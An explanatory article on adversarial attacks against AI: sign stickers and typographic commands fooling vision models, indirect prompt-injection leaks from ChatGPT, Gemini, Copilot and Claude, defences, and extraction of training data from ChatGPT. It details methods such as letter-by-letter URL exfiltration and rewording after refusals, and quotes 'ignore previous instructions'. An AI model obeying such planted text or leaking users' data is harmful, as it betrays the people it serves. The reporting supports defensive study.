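Some of these successes were narrow. In one photograph taken from 5 feet, the first classifier gave the speed limit a 39% probability and the stop sign 30%. The researchers also had full access to both classifiers' parameters, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the share of attacks that produced the intended wrong answer fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

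A car also has to find a sign in the scene before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the models that find signs resisted these attacks. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method had fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The attack used speed-limit signs altered without access to the system's parameters, and the paper reported that they fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions.

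Much of the later research went back to academic models. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses the same American and German sign collections as the 2017 experiments. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places the alterations along the edges of a sign, found that the attack worked less often as the camera moved away. But the printed signs were only A4 size, so the attack might work from farther away on a full-sized sign.

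### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues asked whether attacks developed on academic models would also work on commercial ones, and whether fooling the model would be enough to fool the car. The published attacks mainly aim either to hide a real sign or to make the system register a fake one. Existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of commercial systems, but an attack that always worked in one case was not reliable in others, which lowered the overall success rates.

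Wang and colleagues identify one potential major cause, a feature common in today's commercial systems that they call spatial memorisation. Once a system with this feature has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory as the car moves on, even if it fails to recognise the sign in later video frames.

Most earlier studies scored an attack by the share of images it fooled, which can overstate its effect on a car that remembers the signs it has seen. Suppose the car examines 20 frames as it approaches a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. Those studies would report a 90% success rate. But the car has to recognise the sign only once, so the attack must work in all 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of that would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a 99% chance per frame, the attack would still hide the sign on only about 82% of approaches.

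Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, so a design that weakens one kind of attack can strengthen another. If errors in each frame were independent, an attack that produces a false reading in only 10% of frames would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 frames, and the car would then retain the false reading. The contrast would be less extreme in practice. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to come in runs, and a system may require several matching frames before it accepts a sign.

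The stop-sign stickers show how much the choice of measure matters. In the drive-by test, the classifier did not output the attackers' intended label in 15.2% of the frames. If it recognised the stop sign correctly in even one of those frames, a car that remembers signs might have stored it, though it might also have stored a speed limit that did not exist. Memory offers no protection when an attack works from every distance at which the camera can read the sign, because the system never gets a correct reading to store.

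Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as tests, and some of the commercial products they tested proved vulnerable. A criminal could cause an accident more easily by covering or removing a stop sign, which works on people as well as cars. An adversarial sticker is useful mainly to an attacker who wants the car to make a mistake while everyone nearby sees a normal sign. A wrong reading is more dangerous in a car that adjusts its own speed, because a driver who is still in charge can see the sign and ignore the display.

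### Signs that give orders

A conventional sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs. Some experimental robots and vehicles instead use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text, to describe a scene and decide what to do next. The model converts the image and its written instructions into the same internal form before it generates an answer, so words in the image can influence the answer much as the instructions do.

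Researchers call the misuse of such words a typographic attack. In the basic form, an attacker puts a misleading label on an object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests printed stickers on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) went further and used signs to give a vehicle commands, a physical form of indirect prompt injection.

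The attacker in the threat model can put up a sign where the camera will see it, but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker can also send test queries to the vehicle's model and knows the standing instructions the vehicle gives it. The attacker chooses the sign in two stages. First, a second language model proposes short commands, a program pastes each one into pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next proposals. Then an optimiser tries combinations of wording and colour, keeps the most successful ones and samples more like them. It looks for one sign that works across many pictures, because the attacker does not know exactly what the camera will see.

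Burbano and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty rooftop and a dangerous one. DriveLM, a research system for autonomous driving, had to choose a manoeuvre based on six camera images. CloudTrack, a research system that searches for objects from a drone, had to find a particular police car. The team ran each task with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures the optimiser had not used.

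| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o was more reliable than InternVL when not under attack, but it was also more vulnerable to attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better text recognition. InternVL's results need more caution because, in the driving task, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time when there was no sign.

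Both the wording and the appearance of the sign mattered. In the landing task, a sign with poorly chosen words worked on GPT-4o only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. Better words raised the rate to 25.5% in plain colours and 72.75% in optimised colours. SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a separate sign for each image in a single attempt, worked 6.25% of the time on the same pictures. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby can read.

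The team also tested the landing attack in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed continuously as it descended. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labeled that roof safe.

For a physical test, the researchers put a second robot in the path of a small robotic car, so the correct decision was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the obstacle or placed it to one side, and photographed the scene from the car in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

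These results do not show how a car on sale today would respond, because they come from research systems running general-purpose models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Most of the rates also count single images, a measure that made the earlier sticker attacks look stronger than they proved to be against commercial cars. The simulated landings are better evidence because the attack had to determine where the drone landed.

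An attacker can also use a sign to reduce a system's availability by slowing its response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a search for text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. The delay could matter as much as a wrong answer if the robot has to react quickly.

Blocking all text would stop these attacks, but a vehicle sometimes has to obey a written sign that nobody planned for, such as one held up by a worker directing traffic. Authenticating signs on a public street is no easier. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a narrower defence to CLIP, a model that many vision-language systems use to process images. The method locates the internal components through which irrelevant text distorts the result and adjusts their influence without retraining the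 model. The paper reports substantial improvements at recognising objects and answering questions about images. This helps with misleading labels, but a command on a sign may be relevant to the task and still be malicious. Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission, but they do not yet offer a way to do this.

### Training on attacks

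The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training formula. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) gives the general form, which in the notation used here is:

θ* = arg min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E stands for the average over the training data, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each example, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed examples. This takes more computation than ordinary training because the computer has to attack the current model at every step.

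Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this defence on handwritten digits, training a network with equal weight on clean and altered examples. Its error rate on images altered by the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly. But when the network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training. Later attacks take many smaller steps and find changes that a single step misses.

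Researchers have since agreed on tougher tests. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), the usual benchmark is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run together, and the RobustBench project uses it to compare models on equal terms. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under attack, and its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without one.

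Making a model robust can greatly reduce its accuracy on unaltered images when they are harder to classify than handwritten digits. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The robust models classified between 50% and 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 93.58% for an ordinary reference model. Older or smaller designs could explain some of this gap, but a substantial gap remained in comparisons with ordinary models of the same design. When an attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the robust models classified between 26% and 64% of the attacked photographs correctly.

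The results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. With a limit of 8 steps per colour value, robust accuracy ranged from 27% to 64%. Some robust models matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of an ordinary one, but only when the benchmark limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Researchers are still trying to make models robust with less loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better average of clean and robust accuracy than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories.

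For a car, a 10-point drop in clean accuracy could do more harm than the attack the training guards against, because the car passes ordinary signs on every journey and may never pass an adversarial one. These benchmarks also measure resistance only to the changes in Δ, which are faint and spread across the whole image. The stop-sign stickers changed a small area a great deal, and a written command on a sign is easy to see. A developer could include stickers and written commands in the training, but would have to anticipate what attackers will use. Burbano and colleagues leave to future work whether this would stop their signs.

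## Hidden instructions that make AI assistants leak private data

An AI assistant connected to an email account reads whatever arrives there, including messages from strangers. This makes it vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which Burbano and colleagues carried out on robots by using printed signs. Instructions planted in an email, a shared file or a web page can make the assistant leak any private data it can open for its user. The attacker does not have to recover anything from the model's training data or find an unprotected server.

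Radware, a cybersecurity company, demonstrated two such attacks on ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the first, ShadowLeak, in August 2025. Within two months, Radware had bypassed the fix with a new attack it called ZombieAgent, which OpenAI stopped in December.

### An email that Deep Research obeyed

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the attacker sends the victim what looks like a routine email about a company restructuring. Instructions in the email, which the attacker can hide in tiny or white-on-white text, tell Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox, then open a URL with those details added to the end.

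The attack takes effect when the victim gives the agent an ordinary task, such as asking Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee. The agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine message from the personnel department that contains the employee's details. It then requests the attacker's web page, with those details in the address. Web servers commonly record every address that visitors request, so the request itself delivers the data. The victim sees no sign of this and gets no chance to refuse.

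Radware needed several attempts to make the attack work. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's own wish. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and wrote instructions that named the one for opening web pages, which worked some of the time. Telling the agent to retry after a failure helped. It still refused to put readable personal details into a web address, so they told it to encode the details first, supposedly for security. Anyone can reverse this encoding, but the part of the system that opened web pages now received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran.

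Before ShadowLeak, attacks sent data out through the victim's own computer. One example is EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Aim Security made public in June 2025. Attackers could use it to extract data through an image that the victim's computer loaded from an external server. An employer can monitor or block such traffic, but ShadowLeak sent its request from OpenAI's servers, where the employer's security software could not detect it.

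Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published the attack on 18 September.

### Why a model follows instructions in an email

The emails reach the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the model's calculation prevents words in an email from having the same effect as words in the request. Training can make this rarer. However, Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models still cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

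Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the problem as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, I stands for the instructions, D for the data the assistant has fetched, and A for the text that the attacker has placed in that data. The injection succeeds when:

LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

The model produces almost the same output as if the attacker had typed A into the instructions. A developer cannot prevent this by stopping D from influencing the output, because a summary of an email has to depend on the email. The developer needs the email to affect the summary but not the assistant's actions, yet the model computes both in the same way.

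### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can control, and has some way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

Deep Research met all three conditions when a user connected it to Gmail and the web. The inbox contained the private data, outside text let the attacker give the assistant instructions, and web requests let the assistant send the data to the attacker. Without web requests, the attacker might have spoiled the report but would have learned nothing. An inbox alone meets two of the conditions because it holds private messages and accepts text from strangers, and an assistant that can also send email meets the third.

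By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of examples of such leaks. He names 17 affected products and features, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by closing the outgoing channel, which left the model as susceptible to hidden instructions as before. OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak in the same way.

### Spelling out data one letter at a time

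OpenAI's first fix restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT would no longer add anything to an address, such as a stolen name, even when instructed to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this with a prepared list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The malicious email contained instructions for ChatGPT to spell out the private information by opening the matching addresses in order. ChatGPT never altered an address, but the attacker could read the information from the sequence of requests.

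The fix controlled what an address contained, but the choice between addresses also carries information. Choosing one of n addresses conveys up to log₂ n bits. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, n is 37, so each request conveys up to 5.2 bits, or one character. A 40-character name and home address would take 40 requests. To keep the characters in order, Radware supplied separate addresses for each position in a block of text. A ten-character block needs 36 × 10 = 360 addresses for the letters and digits, which a program can generate instantly.

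Radware also made the attack persist by using ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using this memory after opening a connected account in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use the memory first and then open the account. The researchers put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved two rules in its memory. The first was to read and obey a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote anything, and the second was to remember any sensitive information the user shared. Starting a new chat did not remove the rules. In other demonstrations, Radware changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice, and collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could email the same instructions to the victim's contacts.

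Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware's account does not describe the second fix.

Later that month, OpenAI described a stronger rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent index has already found it on the public web, and otherwise warns the user. An address containing a victim's name would fail this test, but an attacker might get a set of fixed pages into the index. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, security researcher Johann Rehberger suggests also preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. He expects this to hinder letter-by-letter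 leaks but not eliminate them. For example, Radware's use of a separate address for each position would avoid repeats within a block.

A similar leak appeared in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Its tool for reading web pages could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited those links. Paul's website led Claude through nested pages, one letter at a time, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

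### Leaks through a calendar and a Microsoft link

An assistant can leak data without opening a web page if it can write somewhere the attacker can read. In January 2026, The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that Miggo Security had used Google's Gemini assistant to extract private meetings from Google Calendar. The attacker sent the target an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. When the target later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised a day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the target a harmless answer. The attacker could read the new event if the target's calendar settings allowed it, as many companies' settings did. Google has fixed the flaw.

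Reprompt, which Varonis disclosed the same month, affected Microsoft Copilot but not enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click one genuine Microsoft link, according to The Hacker News. The link contained a prompt that Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. Copilot's safeguards against leaks checked only the initial request, so the prompt made Copilot repeat each action. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, which could build on Copilot's last answer, and the exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Inspecting the original link did not reveal what the attacker took later. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

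### False facts instead of commands

Many defences against prompt injection look for text that reads like an order. Choi and colleagues evaded these defences by planting false facts, a method they call agent data injection.

The data that an assistant receives come in labelled pieces. With an email, the mail service supplies the sender's name, the sender writes the body, and punctuation marks where one piece ends and the next begins. The attacker writes a body that imitates this punctuation, so that the model mistakes part of it for a second email from someone the user trusts. To add this to the earlier formula, split the data D into a trusted part T, such as the sender's name, and an untrusted part U, such as the body. The attack succeeds when:

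LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The assistant still performs the user's task, but it relies on the attacker's facts. Conventional software prevents this confusion by altering any punctuation in the body so that it no longer counts as a boundary. Language models interpret punctuation less strictly, and in tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the attack still succeeded 41.8% of the time with altered quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place.

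Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on products already in use. A planted product review could make three web-browsing agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, click a "Buy Now" button while looking for more reviews. Three programming assistants, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, could mistake a stranger's comment for advice from the person in charge of a software project. They would then run the stranger's command on the user's computer if the user approved it. These demonstrations did not steal private data, but someone who can run commands on a computer can usually copy files from it.

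ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack on buttons because it gives each item on a page a random identifier. The other browser agents number the items in order, so an attacker can predict a real button's number and reuse it.

The team first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside an agent. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% with descriptions of web pages. They then tested complete agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking and other services. An agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2% of 935 hidden commands, but 49.1% of 108 attacks that used false data succeeded. The table shows how three defences changed the 49.1% figure and how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

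| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts the use of tools | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict setting, which tracks where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A filter designed to detect injected commands caught none of the 108 attacks, which contained no commands. The very low success rate for hidden commands warrants some caution because those commands came from an existing benchmark. *CARI* (2026), which examines attacks on programming agents, notes that attacks adapted to a defence may still get past it.

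Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all confirmed that the attack was valid, but that none had told his team of a fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

### What attackers have put on live websites

The leaks from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude described above were all researchers' demonstrations. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that data thefts occurred before the December fix. But an AI system generated that summary, and Radware's report documents no thefts, so the claim has no support. The Hacker News also reports no real-world abuse of EchoLeak.

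People other than researchers have also tried prompt injection. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten sets of hidden instructions it had found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several. Two were fairly mild. One was meant to stop AI systems from answering questions about a page, and the other told them to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Others were more dangerous. One was meant to make a programming assistant delete files, another was meant to obtain a secret key to an online service, and a third gave full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal.

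The article names no victim. Forcepoint considers the PayPal instructions ready to use in an attack because they specify the exact amount and every step, but those details show only what their author intended. The request for a key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of an exercise. Many of the instructions used stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which are much cruder than Radware's email.

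The lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that no one's data has been stolen. An attack like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's screen or on their employer's network, so victims would have little reason to report it.

### How often current models still give in

Developers train models to follow trusted instructions and ignore any in the data they process. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after a hundred would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but in some situations attacks seem to fail however often they are tried.

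The results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Such safeguards worked better in Anthropic's own browser tests, where they reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

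Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Willison reports that Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with three of its latest models, and all 720 injection attempts failed.

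Even if no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario are probably not independent. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, an attacker who reached 100,000 assistants could steal from 400 people. For this reason, Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

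These figures are weak evidence about other companies' assistants. VentureBeat compared the companies' published safety documents in June 2026. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 included only one score, for known attacks through connected accounts, and Google's documentation for its Gemini 3 models included none for prompt injection.

### Asking the user

Many assistants ask for approval before they do anything risky, which helps only if users notice when something is wrong. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published this comparison when it made auto mode the default on most plans, so it had an interest in the result. But the low refusal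 rate is plausible, since people who approve dozens of routine requests tend to stop reading them.

The request may also give the user too little information. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but Choi and colleagues found that it did not identify the item or give a reason for clicking it. The programming assistants explained their proposed commands, but based the explanations on the attacker's false claims.

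A more useful confirmation request would show the user exactly what data is about to be sent. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This works only if the mechanism recognises the information, which an attacker might try to disguise by encoding it, as in ShadowLeak.

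### Removing permissions

Security engineers try to give each program only the access it needs, a principle they call least privilege. For an assistant, this means removing at least one of Willison's three conditions. He considers the outgoing channel the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. It is not designed to block hidden instructions, so an email containing them could still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that they lose some functions by using it.

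Ordinary software can enforce such limits, and attackers cannot persuade it to make exceptions as they might persuade a model. But the limits can have gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that injected instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Salesforce's list of trusted sites included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data from the company's AI agent.

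Users can also limit what an attacker could steal, for instance by connecting an assistant to one folder instead of a whole account. Willison advises programmers to give their agents passwords and keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, aims to keep the assistant's access while limiting what outside text can influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier design works. A planning model receives the user's request, but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program that sets out the task's steps. A separate, quarantined model extracts values such as dates and addresses from the outside text, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

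Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's latest invoice. The planning model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A hidden command to forward the whole inbox does nothing, because the program contains no such step. The attacker could still send a false invoice with a different account number, and *SPA* (2026) points out that this kind of attack needs no command. The labels are meant to stop it by showing that the account number came from an email, so a rule can block the payment unless the number matches one the user has already saved.

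How much usefulness the assistant loses depends on the task and on how strict the rules are. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simplified version of the design, with the two models but without the full system of labels. None of 210 attempts to leak data succeeded, and the assistant still produced adequate summaries of nine out of ten harmless web pages. Summarising suits this design, however, because the steps are the same whatever the page contains.

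The strict version that Choi and colleagues tested also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which step runs next. It stopped every false-data attack, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. A less strict setting let 23.1% of the attacks through, which the researchers traced to a bug that dropped some of the labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more favourable, citing earlier AgentDojo results in which the drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest. It predicts that this drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

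Deep Research would be a difficult case for CaMeL. If the user asks only for a summary of the day's emails, the planning model can write the whole program in advance, and a hidden instruction to open a web page has no effect. But people use a research assistant largely because it can use what it reads in one source to decide where to look next, and a strict separation would restrict that ability.

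## Recovering private data from a finished model

A ChatGPT user can protect an inbox from attacks like ShadowLeak by disconnecting it, but text already used to train a model is much harder to withdraw. The model can memorize passages word for word, and anyone who can query it may be able to extract them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from the publicly available ChatGPT for $200 in query fees. Some of the passages contained strangers' phone numbers and email addresses.

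### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that anyone could download. They prompted it with short pieces of web text and searched Google for the output. One passage gave the contact details of a researcher who had put them online. The searching was slow, and the confirmed passages made up only about 0.00001% of the training data.

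Nasr and colleagues automated the search for copied training data, starting with nine open models whose training data is public. Each model generated a billion tokens in response to five-token snippets of Wikipedia, and a program compared the output with the training data. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to a copied passage at least 50 tokens long. A version of this attack almost failed on ChatGPT, which then ran gpt-3.5-turbo. Only 0.02% of the output was copied. The model's developers had trained it to converse instead of continuing a text, and probably also to withhold training data.

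Milad Nasr found a way around this by accident on 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for another paper. When he told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it wrote the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied from the web. According to his team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, over 5% of the output in the strongest version of the attack was copied text.

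Nasr and colleagues can only partly explain why this works. In a related OpenAI model whose probabilities are available, they found that the probability of writing the word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. This happened only with words that form a single token. During training, developers join many documents together with a marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. The researchers suspect that a long run of one token has the same effect, so the model continues as if starting a new document. They found signs of this inside Meta's LLaMA 7B, but LLaMA did not then emit training data.

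The longest passage the team recovered from ChatGPT was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. Others included complete poems, computer code, the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and a Bitcoin address. The team checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, including names with birthdays, street addresses and social media handles, and found that 16.9% contained memorised examples. The details were genuine in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, and invented in the rest.

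An attacker could not choose whose details would appear. Nasr and colleagues could confirm only text that existed in public collections of web pages, so a search engine might have found the same details. The direct harm is therefore smaller than a reader might infer from the numbers, although a model can keep details that someone has since deleted from the web. The danger is greater for a model trained on medical notes or company email, and they warn against using language models for such purposes without extreme safeguards.

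### Checking that the text was real

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers combined four large public datasets into nine terabytes of text as a substitute. They then built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The sorting lets a program find a passage quickly, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

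A match proves little if the model could have produced the same words by chance. To see how long a chance match could be, the team compared the datasets with news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They therefore required matches of at least 50 tokens, twice that length, and excluded predictable text such as lists of numbers. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) would tighten this kind of check by measuring how readily a model produces comparable text it never trained on, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability exceeds the resulting threshold.

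The substitute dataset missed many passages that were on the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, but only 70 of the 494 had matched their nine terabytes. More queries would probably have recovered much more text, since ChatGPT had emitted over 93% of the recovered passages only once and the attack was still finding new material when the money ran out. By comparing ChatGPT with an open model that they had queried far more heavily, the researchers estimated that it had memorised about a gigabyte of text, assuming the two models behave alike.

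### What OpenAI changed

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, and 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms.

OpenAI had blocked one exploit, but the researchers did not consider the problem solved because the model still held its memorised training data. To measure how well the chatbot's conversational style masked this data, they had taken 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and asked it to complete them. It completed only 3.5%, while the related model with less conversational training completed 75%. An auditor who tested only the chatbot this way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

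*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a commercial model's safety training and recover thousands of training examples.

### Why models memorise

Memorisation means that training has given a particular sequence a very high probability, well beyond what the general patterns of language would justify. It follows from the training formula. Suppose a document contains a phone number with ten random digits, each of which is one token. A model that can predict only that digits come next gives each one a probability of 1/10, for a loss of about 2.3 per digit and 23 in total. No rule learned from other documents can reduce that loss, so the model can lower it only by storing the number. Storing an ordinary sentence reduces the loss much less, because the model can already predict most of it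 from grammar and common knowledge.

Rare strings are therefore worth storing, but a single small training step seldom stores one completely. If the same string appears on 100 pages, it counts 100 times in the total loss, and training adjusts the parameters 100 times to make it more likely. Training for several epochs, or passes over the data, has the same effect. The strings most at risk are both repeated and unlike anything else in the data, such as the contact details at the foot of every message someone posts to a public mailing list.

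Larger models memorise more because they can store more strings without making their other predictions worse. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, copied passages made up 0.29% of the output of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and 0.79% with 65 billion. They extracted nearly a gigabyte of text from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that compresses to a few gigabytes, and concluded that about a tenth of its capacity held verbatim text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that also found that memorisation rises with size and repetition. That research found more memorisation in languages with less training text, at least among similar languages.

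### Whole books from commercial models

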